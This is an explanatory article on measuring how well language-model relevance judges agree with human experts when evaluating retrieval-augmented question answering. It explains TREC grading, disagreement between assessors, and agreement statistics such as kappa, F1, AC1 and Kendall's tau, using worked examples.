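# Checking language-model relevance labels against human experts in retrieval-augmented question answering

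## Relevance labels, expert ground truth and language-model judges

In retrieval-augmented question answering (RAG), a search system finds passages in a collection of texts and a language model uses them to write an answer. The answer depends a good deal on which passages the search finds. To measure the search, developers need to know which passages are relevant to which questions, and they record each judgement as a relevance label.

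People used to supply these labels. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one evaluation at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests of search systems that the US standards institute NIST organises. Assessors read more than 86,000 documents for 50 questions, which took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000. Language models now do much of this work for far less money. It is still uncertain how closely their labels agree with those of a competent person, and whose labels should be used for the comparison.

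### One question through the system

Suppose a gardener types "how deep should I plant tulip bulbs" into a RAG system that searches gardening advice. The search component compares the question with every passage in the collection and passes the best five to a language model, which writes "About 15 centimetres". Nobody labels passages during ordinary use, but when developers test the system, they take a set of questions, gather the passages that competing versions of the search return, and have someone read each passage and grade its relevance. They use these labels to score each version and keep the better one. Some systems also grade passages while answering a question and discard the poor ones before the model writes, so a wrong label can change the answer.

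The harm from a wrong label is harder to see in testing. Suppose version A of the search returns two passages that give a planting depth and three on the history of tulips, while version B returns three that give a depth and two on where to buy bulbs. Correct labels put B ahead, three to two. A labeller who accepts anything about tulips gives both versions five out of five, which hides the difference. A labeller who accepts the history but rejects the shopping advice puts A ahead, five to three, and the developers keep the worse search. A wrongly accepted passage is called a false positive, and a wrongly rejected one is called a false negative.

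Random mistakes of this sort tend to even out over many questions. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), drawing on their work on Microsoft's search engine Bing, point out in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that consistent mistakes do not. In their example, a group of labellers fails to see that some searchers only want to reach a particular website. A search system then never gets credit for finding that site, and buying more labels from the same people does not help.

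### The four grades

TREC's assessors have graded passages on the same four-point scale since *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020). The table paraphrases each grade and gives an invented passage as an example.

| Grade | Meaning | Passage for "how deep should I plant tulip bulbs" | Counts as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, perfectly relevant | All about the question, with the exact answer | "Plant tulip bulbs 15 cm deep, measured from the base of the bulb to the surface." | Yes |
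| 2, highly relevant | Some answer, but unclear or buried in other material | "October went on the borders. The tulips went in at about three times their own height, then the alliums, and then it rained and we gave up on the lawn." | Yes |
| 1, related | On the subject, but no answer | "Tulips like sun and good drainage. Buy firm bulbs and plant them in late autumn." | No |
| 0, irrelevant | Nothing to do with the question | "An LED bulb uses a fraction of the electricity of a filament bulb." | No |

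Grade 1 is for passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. The passage about sun and drainage mentions tulips, bulbs and planting, so it shares nearly as much vocabulary with the question as the perfect passage does, but it doesn't give the planting depth. According to *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025), TREC's organisers count grades 3 and 2 as relevant and grades 1 and 0 as not relevant when they need a yes/no label for this task. A yes/no comparison therefore detects confusion between grades 1 and 2 but not between grades 2 and 3.

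The cut-off is specific to passages. For whole documents, *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) defines grade 1 as a document with some relevant information, possibly very little, and counts it as relevant. Anyone comparing figures from the two tasks has to check which rule applies. Ranking measures that keep all four grades don't apply a cut-off. In nDCG, the main measure for the passage task, an on-topic passage that doesn't answer the question still earns some credit, because each passage contributes its grade divided by the logarithm of its position plus one. The total is then divided by that of the best possible ordering.

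Real labels are less clear-cut than invented ones. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) print one passage per grade from the 2019 data. The grade 1 example is clear. The searcher wants a definition of "declaratory judgment", and the passage describes patent disputes that involved such judgments without defining the term. The grade 2 example is harder to defend. The searcher wants to know the difference between two McDonald's burgers, and the passage compares their prices in Manhattan, which may not be the difference the searcher had in mind.

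### What a judge receives and returns

A judge, in this field, is a language model that gives relevance labels. (The people who do so are assessors or experts.) In the simplest arrangement it receives a question, one passage and the grade definitions, and returns a number. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, published a widely used prompt of this kind, an open-source reconstruction of the Bing method, and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced. In paraphrase, the core of it runs:

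> Here are a query and a passage. Grade the passage from 0 to 3, using these four definitions. Consider what the searcher probably wanted. Rate how well the passage fits that intent, then how trustworthy it is. Weigh the two and give one whole number as the final score, without reasons.

For the passage about sun and drainage, the right output is a final score of 1.

The full prompt also contains an instruction that is hard to reconcile with its own definitions of the grades. It reserves grade 1 for passages "somewhat related to the topic" and grade 3 for passages that refer only and entirely to the topic. The sun-and-drainage passage is entirely about growing tulips, so this instruction could justify a 3, although the passage should get a 1 under the definitions. The instruction encourages grading a passage on its subject rather than on whether it answers the question, but Upadhyay and colleagues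 used only this wording, so their results cannot show how much it matters.

Other prompts deliberately define relevance differently. In their experiments on older TREC news documents, Thomas and colleagues told the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and to mark a page as relevant if any of it would be useful in the report. The sun-and-drainage passage would easily count as relevant under that definition. Good performance under one definition of relevance doesn't show that a judge can apply the other.

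The judge also has no information about the searcher's purpose beyond what is in the prompt. Older TREC questions came with a written description and a "narrative" that explained which pages should count as relevant. The narrative for the query "hubble telescope achievements" excluded pages that dealt only with the telescope's faults and repairs. Thomas and colleagues could include that text in the prompt. The passage task has no such text, so the judge has to infer the intent from a few typed words, as the assessors did.

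The format of the output also needs checking, because a program has to read the number and models do not always supply one in the expected form. Thomas and colleagues had to drop 90 of 96,000 results from an in-house version of GPT-4. Benescu and de Jong left a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, out of their comparison after it failed to return a bare grade for 7,473 of 9,260 pairs. Such failures are little evidence of whether the model could tell a good passage from a bad one.

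### Whose label is the reference?

Researchers check a language-model judge by comparing its labels with a reference set of human labels, often called the "gold standard" or "ground truth". The human labels come from several kinds of people, who differ enough to affect the result.

The person who asked a question is best placed to judge relevance, since only that person knows what the question was for. Thomas and colleagues call only that person's labels "gold" and treat any departure from them as an error. Such labels are scarce. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008), a review of half a century of retrieval tests, found that researchers used real questioners least often as judges because they are the hardest to recruit.

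A trained assessor knows how to apply a grading scale but need not know the subject. TREC, for example, has employed retired intelligence analysts. In TREC's earlier news-search tests, the assessor who labelled the documents had also written the question, which is close to the ideal. The passage task instead takes its questions from Bing's search logs, so an assessor at NIST had to infer what the searcher might have meant. Many published comparisons between language-model judges and "human ground truth" use labels from assessors who did not write the questions.

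Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, can see that a passage states the wrong rule or confuses two conditions, but they may have had little practice with grading scales. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, usually have neither the subject knowledge nor the grading practice. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, found that crowd labels shift with fatigue, the time of day and what the worker has just seen. An "expert label" in the strict sense comes from a trained assessor or a domain expert, and it is worth finding out which before reading any agreement figure.

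### How much assessors disagree

The first recorded test of retrieval systems ended because the judges could not agree on relevance labels. According to Saracevic, two groups with rival indexing methods in the early 1950s searched the same 15,000 documents for the same 98 requests, and each judged the results. After each group had looked at the other's list and conceded some documents, agreement was still 30.9%, and the test went no further. Saracevic writes that the field learned from this never to use more than one judge per question. When only one person judges each question, the labels can't show any disagreement, which is partly why they look like ground truth.

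Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, measured how disagreement between assessors affects the ranking of search systems. For 49 TREC questions, two further assessors independently relabelled up to 200 documents that the original assessor had called relevant and 200 that they had rejected. All three assessors agreed on about 30% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. In a second study, with relabelling at the University of Waterloo, the overlap was 33%. Voorhees then ranked dozens of search systems with each set of labels, and the rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings, where 1 means an identical order and -1 a reversed one, was between 0.89 and 0.95.

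Two reasons for this, both dating from work in the 1960s, are that scores are averaged over many questions and that assessors disagree mostly about borderline documents. Both reasons also limit how reassuring the result is. Saracevic notes that for a single question the order of systems can change a great deal with the assessor. Averaging makes this tolerable for a developer who compares two search engines over hundreds of questions, but it doesn't help a RAG system that filters passages for one user's question.

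Voorhees's assessors were also all of similar standing. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups: "gold" judges who had written the questions and knew the task, "silver" judges who knew the task but had not written the questions, and "bronze" judges with neither qualification. Agreement on individual labels was low throughout. Silver labels still ranked the systems almost as gold labels did, with a tau of about 0.95, but tau for bronze labels fell to 0.73 on one measure and 0.66 on another. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to stand in for the experts.

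Health questions show one way this happens. In *Assessors Agreement*, Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) took paid medical students as their reference and had laypeople label the same web pages. Using the laypeople's labels changed the ranking of systems considerably, with a tau between 0.67 and 0.75. Swapping labels among the paid students left tau at 0.90 or above, but only 13 of the 66 queries had two such labels to swap, so that figure overstates their agreement. A group of unpaid medical students tended to judge pages against the words of the query, whereas the paid students asked whether a page pointed to the right diagnosis. The unpaid students also gave higher grades on average, and the laypeople showed a similar pattern. People were therefore giving pages credit for being on topic long before this became a concern with language models.

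The closest evidence for the short passages that RAG systems use comes from *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025). Eight retrieval researchers relabeled passages from the 2019 TREC task, with two researchers assigned to each question. On the four-grade scale, their agreement with the original assessors was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With yes/no labels, kappa rose to about 0.3. System rankings were again similar under the original and new labels, with a tau of about 0.9.

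One of the disputed queries was "is cdg airport in main paris". Both researchers required a distance or travel time for a high grade, but they disagreed about the lower grades. One accepted passages about the cost of getting to the airport, while the other required some mention of its location, and both readings are reasonable. Parry and colleagues also sorted the passages by their new labellers' average grades and scored that ordering against the original labels, as if it had come from a search system. The ordering scored 0.81 out of 1 on nDCG over the first ten results. They suggest treating this score as a practical ceiling, since a system that scores higher may only have learned the habits of one group of assessors.

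"Ground truth" is therefore a convention. Researchers agree to treat one qualified person's reading as correct so that everyone can measure against the same thing. This is reasonable for comparing systems, but it makes a judge harder to check, because a label that differs from the reference may be a mistake or may be what another assessor would have said. Thomas and colleagues call every difference an error, which is justified only when the reference comes from the person who asked the question, as theirs does. In other cases, a judge's agreement with an expert needs to be reported alongside the agreement between experts.

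### Relevance, support and correctness

A relevance label records how relevant a passage is to a question, regardless of the answer the system writes. People who evaluate RAG systems often confuse it with two judgements that do involve the answer. The first is whether a passage supports the answer, meaning that a reader could confirm the answer from the passage. The second is whether the answer matches a reference answer written in advance. The tulip question, with "about 15 cm" as its reference answer, shows that the three judgements can differ.

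| System's answer | Passage it cites | Passage relevant? | Passage supports answer? | Answer matches reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About 15 cm" | The grade 3 passage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "About 30 cm" | The grade 3 passage | Yes | No | No |
| "Plant them in late autumn" | The grade 1 passage | No | Yes | No |
| "About 15 cm" | The grade 1 passage | No | No | Yes |

Someone who checks only citations would miss the problem in the third row. The passage supports every word of the answer, but the gardener still does not know how deep to dig. In the last row, the model presumably relied on what it learned in training. Its answer is right, but the citation provides no evidence for it, and checking only the final answer would not reveal that the search failed.

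None of the three judgements is the same as a judgement of truth, either. Faggioli and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for "do lemons cure cancer?" and finds a page that recommends lemons as a treatment. The page is on topic, answers the question directly and would fully support an answer copied from it. They argue that an assessor should still label it not relevant because it is false. The four TREC definitions do not include this condition. Upadhyay and colleagues' prompt includes a trustworthiness rating, but the model decides how much poor trustworthiness should count against a passage that otherwise fits the question perfectly.

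## Precision, recall, F1 and kappa on one worked example

Once a study has chosen its reference labels, it can compare a judge with the expert by counting. Suppose an expert and a judge each give a yes/no label to the same 200 question-passage pairs. The expert labels 40 of them relevant, so the prevalence (the share of pairs that are relevant by expert label) is 20%. The judge labels 60 relevant. These numbers are invented, but they are typical of a judge that labels somewhat too many pairs relevant.

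| | Expert: relevant | Expert: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: relevant | 34 true positives (TP) | 26 false positives (FP) | 60 |
| Judge: not relevant | 6 false negatives (FN) | 134 true negatives (TN) | 140 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

All the usual yes/no agreement figures come from these four counts.

| Figure | Formula | Value | Errors that lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pairs | 168 / 200 = 0.84 | Both kinds equally |
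| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 34 / 60 = 0.57 | False positives |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 34 / 40 = 0.85 | False negatives |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 68 / 100 = 0.68 | Both kinds, with no credit for true negatives |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.22 / 0.38 = 0.58 | Both kinds, after a deduction for luck |

Accuracy is the least informative of the five measures here, even though it is high. A judge that rejected every passage would score 0.80, because 160 of the 200 are irrelevant. Precision is low because 26 of the 60 passages this judge accepts are irrelevant. If a RAG system used the judge as a filter, over 40% of the passages reaching the answer-writing model would be unhelpful. The filter would also discard 6 of the 40 relevant passages, which lowers recall.

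F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that accepted everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is a respectable 0.60, but F1 is 0.33. (Researchers also use the name F1 for a measure of word overlap between two answers, which is a different calculation.)

Kappa corrects accuracy for chance agreement. The judge accepts 30% of the pairs and the expert accepts 20%. If both had labeled at random in those proportions, they would have accepted the same pair 6% of the time (0.30 × 0.20) and rejected the same pair 56% of the time (0.70 × 0.80), for a chance agreement of 62%. Their actual agreement is 84%, which is 22 points above chance out of a possible 38, so kappa is 22/38, or 0.58.

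Precision and recall depend on whose labels are the reference. If the judge's labels were the reference and the expert's were being tested, the 26 and the 6 would swap, giving a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.57. F1 would still be 0.68, and accuracy and kappa would also stay the same, so none of these three can show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A cautious judge that accepted only 27 passages, 23 of them correctly, would have an F1 of 0.69, nearly the same as that of the judge in the table. But it would reject 17 good passages and accept only 4 bad ones. Anyone choosing between the two judges needs to see precision and recall separately.

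### When relevant passages are rare

Suppose the same judge labels a sample of 1,600 pairs, of which only 5% are relevant. It still finds 85% of the relevant passages and wrongly accepts 16.25% of the others (26 of 160 in the original table). This gives 68 true positives, 12 false negatives, 247 false positives and 1,273 true negatives.

| Figure | 20% relevant | 5% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.84 |
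| Recall | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Gwet's AC1 (explained below) | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The judge assesses passages as well as before, but there are now 19 irrelevant passages for every relevant one, up from four. Each irrelevant passage is another chance for a false positive, so precision and F1 fall steeply. Kappa halves because two labellers who both reject most passages would agree 77% of the time by chance. *Decision-Making Models and Interrater Agreement*, a paper on diagnosis, warns that kappas from different studies may not be comparable, since the same diagnostic process yields different values in samples with different shares of positive cases. The warning also applies to judges that different teams tested on different passages.

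One response is to use only figures that prevalence doesn't affect. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of not-relevant items that the judge correctly rejects. In the worked example that is the average of 0.85 and 0.8375, or 0.84, in both samples. Their argument starts from how a judge distorts a measured rate:

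> measured share of relevant passages = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 30% of the passages that one version of a search system returns are relevant, and 20% of another version's. The judge would report about 37% and 30%. A true gap of 10 points has shrunk to about 7, because the judge multiplies every gap by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.85 − 0.1625 = 0.69. Statisticians call this multiplier Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. (The formula can also be run backwards to correct a judge's scores.)

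Collot and colleagues wanted to compare how often different language models misbehave. Balanced accuracy suits that purpose, but it is less suitable for a RAG filter. In one of their examples, 8.3% of items are positive. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.32, while judge B has 0.57 and 0.41. B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the right choice. A developer who worries about bad passages reaching the answer could reasonably prefer B. Balanced accuracy also stays at 0.84 in the 5% sample above, where almost four in five accepted passages are wrong.

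The calculations above hold the judge's error rates fixed, but real error rates depend on which irrelevant passages are in the sample. Suppose that 40 of the 160 irrelevant passages in the worked example are on topic but don't answer the question, and that the judge accepts 20 of these but only 6 of the 120 passages on other subjects. Adding 600 more passages on other subjects would lower prevalence to 5%, and the judge would wrongly accept about 30 of them. Precision would then fall to 0.38 and kappa would be 0.49, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 if the error rates were fixed. Specificity, which is supposed to stay the same when prevalence changes, would rise from 0.84 to 0.93.

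Unequal error rates, as in the tulip example, can reverse a comparison between search systems. If the version with 30% relevant results has irrelevant results only on other subjects, and the version with 20% has irrelevant results only on topic, the judge's labels give 29% for the better version and 57% for the worse one. A single error rate for the judge does not show this.

### The dispute over AC1

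AC1 is the one figure in the table above that rose when relevant passages became rare. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed it as a replacement for kappa, and in the chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* he calls it a "paradox-resistant alternative". The paradox is that two labellers can agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa, because one label is so common that the formula attributes most of their agreement to chance.

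AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains the reasoning behind that term. Gwet assumes that labellers know the answer for some items and guess the rest by flipping a fair coin. When at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items that involve a guess. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two labellers' positive rates. This makes the chance term 2π(1 − π).

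In the 200-pair table, π is the average of 0.30 and 0.20, or 0.25. The chance term is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.74. In the 5% sample, the chance term falls to 0.22 and AC1 rises to 0.79.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that Gwet attributes the paradox to how kappa calculates expected agreement. This view has some merit. When an expert and a judge both reject a passage about LED bulbs for a question about tulip bulbs, their agreement owes little to chance, yet kappa treats much of this kind of agreement as what two random labellers would have produced. The chance term in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's was already 0.77 in the 5% sample.

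Vach and Gerke object that AC1 gives the same raw agreement more credit when one label dominates, when it should give less because high agreement is then easier to reach. They also point out that AC1 subtracts 2π(1 − π) from agreement, which is odd because this is the probability that two random labellers with the same positive rate would disagree. In their strongest example, two labellers each call 90% of items positive and disagree as often as those totals allow. Their raw agreement is 80%, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

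The worked example supports Vach and Gerke. The judge that labels every passage irrelevant without reading it gets a kappa of 0, but its AC1 is 0.76, slightly higher than the 0.74 of the judge that found 34 of the 40 relevant passages. At 5% prevalence, the first judge's AC1 is 0.95 and the second's is 0.79. The guessing estimate is also odd, because it implies that guesses affected 75% of the pairs in the first sample but only 43% in the second, although the judge's error rates were the same in both.

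The choice between kappa and AC1 depends on how much credit a judge should get for correctly rejecting irrelevant passages. In some medical work, correct rejections deserve full credit because ruling out a disease is an important part of diagnosis. In a pool of search results, most rejections are easy, and a high AC1 may reflect little else. Kappa is therefore safer for checking a relevance judge, provided the study also reports the prevalence of relevant passages. Reporting the four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

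### Why kappa approaches F1

Search has an extra difficulty with true negatives, which is that nobody knows how many there are. A collection may hold millions of passages, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one question, and the number that end up in the sample depends on how the researchers chose it. Written in terms of the four counts, kappa is

> 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN)]

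If TN grows while the other counts stay the same, the terms without TN in the kappa formula become negligible. TN then cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1. In the worked example, kappa is 0.58 with 134 true negatives, 0.66 with 1,000 and 0.68 with 10,000, where it equals F1 to two decimal places. Evans (2025) shows the same convergence in *F-measure* with different counts, where kappa rises from 0.675 towards an F1 of 0.849 as true negatives increase to nearly 40,000.

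Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, drew attention to this link because researchers studying internet search usually lack a well-defined number of negatives and so cannot calculate kappa. They suggested using F1 to measure how well experts agree with each other. Researchers can then compare the average F1 between pairs of experts with the judge's F1 against those experts, on the same scale and without counting the passages that everyone rejected.

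Because of this link, F1 and kappa are close together when most passages in a pool are irrelevant (0.34 and 0.29 in the 5% sample), so reporting both does not provide two separate pieces of evidence. Adding passages that the judge is certain to reject correctly can raise kappa, but only as far as F1, whereas accuracy and AC1 approach 1. With 10,000 true negatives in the worked example, accuracy is above 0.99, even though the judge is still wrong about 26 of the 60 passages it accepts.

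F1 has its own weakness, because random guessing has no fixed score. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement measures, criticises F1 for neglecting true negatives and takes about 0.5 as its neutral value. But a judge that picked 60 of the 200 passages at random would average only about 0.24 here, and less at a lower prevalence. An F1 of 0.5 may therefore be poor or quite good, depending on the sample.

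### Four grades instead of two

The same 200 pairs might break down like this on TREC's scale of 0 to 3. Grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, and summing the cells on each side of that cutoff gives the original counts of 34, 26, 6 and 134.

| Expert's grade | Judge: 0 | Judge: 1 | Judge: 2 | Judge: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | 84 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 120 |
| 1, related | 4 | 16 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
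| 2, highly relevant | 1 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| 3, perfectly relevant | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

The expert and the judge give the same grade to 122 pairs, or 61%. Chance agreement across the four grades is 35%, so plain kappa is 0.40. That figure counts a 2 in place of a 3 as no better than a 0 in place of a 3. Weighted kappa charges more for larger misses. In its most common form, quadratic weighting, each pair's penalty is the square of the difference between the two grades, so that a miss by one grade costs 1, by two grades 4 and by three grades 9. Weighted kappa is then

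> 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The observed penalties in the table add up to 117, or 0.585 per pair. Pairing the judge's grades with the expert's at random would give 2.096 per pair. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.72.

Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Unlike kappa, it pools all the labels before calculating the disagreement expected by chance, so the result of that calculation doesn't depend on which labeller gave which label. It can also handle more than two labellers and missing labels, which makes it useful when several experts have each read part of a sample. The user must choose how to measure the distance between grades. With squared differences, alpha for this table is also 0.72.

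The same labels thus have a kappa of 0.40 or 0.72, depending on the weighting, and published studies use both plain and weighted kappa. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses plain kappa for yes/no labels and quadratic weighting for the four grades. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, use plain kappa for both. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges for a legal RAG system at Bloomberg and recommend AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered grades. GPT-4o had an unweighted kappa of 0.35 and a quadratically weighted AC2 of 0.78. Alpha, which Pradhan and colleagues criticise as misleading for skewed data, was 0.70. Most of the gap between kappa and AC2 therefore probably comes from the credit for near misses and only a little from the treatment of chance, so it is not strong support for AC2.

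Quadratic weighting gives every one-grade error the same weight, which is a drawback for question answering. The judge in the table raised 30 passages from grade 0 to grade 1, which changes nothing for a system that uses only grades 2 and 3. It also raised 15 passages from grade 1 to grade 2, which sends passages that do not answer the question to the answer-writing model. The 30 harmless errors therefore count twice as much in total as the 15 harmful ones. This judge has a weighted kappa of 0.72 but still accepts half of the on-topic passages that contain no answer.

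### Measuring overrating

The mean signed difference is the simplest measure of the direction of the errors, which none of the coefficients so far shows. It is the judge's grade minus the expert's, averaged over all pairs. In the table, the judge's grades average 0.97 and the expert's 0.675, a difference of +0.295. With yes/no labels, it is false positives minus false negatives, divided by the number of pairs, or (26 − 6) / 200 = +0.10.

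Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, call this figure "mean bias" and also report the share of passages that the judge overrated. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, overrated 47% of passages from the 2019 TREC task and underrated 10%, for a mean bias of +0.46 of a grade. In the worked table, the judge overrated 32% and underrated 7%.

A mean error near zero doesn't make a judge accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *NormasTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared language-model judges with the average label of the expert auditors who had read each Brazilian legal document, on a scale from 0 to 2. With a simple style of prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a mean error of only +0.08, but its average error regardless of direction was 0.46. The figures for GPT-5 mini were +0.47 and 0.60. DeepSeek's overrating and underrating largely cancelled,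 while most of GPT-5 mini's error was overrating. Lowering every grade might therefore help with GPT-5 mini but would do little for DeepSeek.

### Moving the cut-off

Turning grades into yes/no labels requires choosing the lowest grade that counts as relevant, and that choice changes all the figures. Here are the three possible cut-offs for the 200 pairs.

| Counts as relevant | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
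|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1, 2 and 3 | 40% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Grades 2 and 3 | 20% | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Grade 3 only | 7.5% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The lowest cut-off gives the best results because it removes the hardest decision, which is telling passages that answer the question from passages that are only on the same subject. The judge wrongly accepted 20 on-topic passages at the higher cut-off, but these now count as correct because the expert's grade of 1 is enough. A study can therefore report a high F1 for a judge that makes this distinction poorly. Moving the cut-off also changes prevalence, which affects precision, F1 and kappa as explained earlier.

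The cut-off for relevance can change which judge looks better. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) collected 42 sets of labels for the same 4,423 pairs from the TREC 2023 task. One set came from a small classifier that combined the outputs of Llama 3 models, and another came from GPT-4 with a simple prompt. When grades 1 and above counted as relevant, the Llama set had the higher kappa, 0.40 against 0.36. When only grades 2 and above counted, the GPT-4 set had the higher kappa, 0.40 against 0.26. Three other sets, all from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, had a kappa of about 0.31 at the lowest cut-off and 0 at the highest, as would happen if the model never gave a 3.

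A single coefficient can miss large differences between label sets on the full scale. Two of the 42 sets in the same collection had the same four-grade kappa, 0.147, but alpha was 0.39 for one and 0.16 for the other. Rahmani and colleagues do not trace the cause for this pair. Most likely, the labels in one set were off by more grades, or more consistently in one direction.

### Kendall's tau and the order of systems

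Developers often care less about individual labels than about which search system comes out on top. Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same systems by going through every pair of systems:

> tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose the expert's labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and the judge's labels rank them B, A, C, D, E. Of the ten pairs of systems, nine are in the same order in both rankings and one, A and B, is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

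Tau would also be 0.8 if the judge had swapped D and E, although only the first swap would lead a developer to choose the wrong system. With more systems, even a high tau allows many reversals. For 35 systems, a tau of 0.9 means that about 30 of the 595 pairs are in the opposite order. These reversals matter less if the systems' scores were close, but tau does not measure the gaps between scores. The result also depends on which systems are compared. Fernandes and colleagues caution that eight of their fifteen systems were variants of one keyword-search method.

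Tau can remain high when kappa is very low. Farzi and Dietz compared GPT-4o's published results on the TREC 2023 task with those of much smaller models given the same prompt. GPT-4o had a four-grade kappa of 0.31 and a tau of 0.91. The smallest model, FLAN-T5-large, had a kappa of only 0.06, but its tau was still 0.87. An intermediate model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had a kappa of 0.19 and a tau of 0.93, which was higher than GPT-4o's. A judge can mislabel many passages and still keep the systems in the same order if it overrates every system's passages by a similar amount.

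### How little 40 relevant passages settle

The recall of 0.85 in the worked example comes from only 40 relevant passages, and a different 40 would have given a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion p based on n cases, is

> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 34 out of 40 it runs from 0.71 to 0.93. The judge might miss more than a quarter of relevant passages or fewer than a tenth. Precision, with 60 accepted passages behind it, could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.68, and an approximate interval for kappa is 0.45 to 0.71.

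The width of the interval for recall depends more on the number of relevant passages than on the size of the whole sample. At 5% prevalence, 200 pairs would include about ten relevant passages. If the judge found nine of them, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.98. An interval of 0.81 to 0.88 requires about 400 relevant passages, which means 2,000 expert labels at 20% prevalence and 8,000 at 5%. Researchers can reduce the number of labels by including more passages that are likely to be relevant, but precision and kappa will then describe the enriched sample rather than the collection.

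Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 200 pairs as independent. If the pairs come from 20 questions with ten passages each, one misunderstood question can produce several errors. A common remedy is the bootstrap, which draws whole questions at random, with repeats, and recalculates the figure thousands of times to see how much it varies. Rankings of systems need such intervals too. Fernandes and colleagues often found a tau above 0.90 with their 46 queries, but the bootstrap interval sometimes extended below 0.90.

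Studies often describe the coefficient with a word instead of reporting the interval. On the usual scale, published by Landis and Koch in 1977, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. On another well-known scale, from Joseph Fleiss, anything from 0.40 to 0.75 is "fair to good" and anything lower is "poor".

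The verbal labels also don't show how the number was calculated. On the same 200 pairs, the judge in the worked example is "fair" by plain four-grade kappa (0.40), "moderate" by yes/no kappa (0.58) and "substantial" by weighted kappa (0.72). At 5% prevalence, the yes/no result drops to "fair" even though the error rates are the same. Some researchers also apply the scale to AC1, but Vach and Gerke reject this because AC1 tends to be higher than kappa. For example, in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis that Gwet co-wrote, one pair of raters was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757).

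Faggioli and colleagues use the same vocabulary in an early test of a language-model judge. They call the kappa of 0.26 between GPT-3.5 and TREC assessors "fair", compared with a "moderate" 0.52 between two kinds of human labels in a similar experiment. The two figures are hard to compare because they come from different samples, and a change in prevalence alone halved kappa in the worked example. A sound comparison needs a second expert to label the same passages as the judge.

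## Web search passages: the first comparisons with trained assessors

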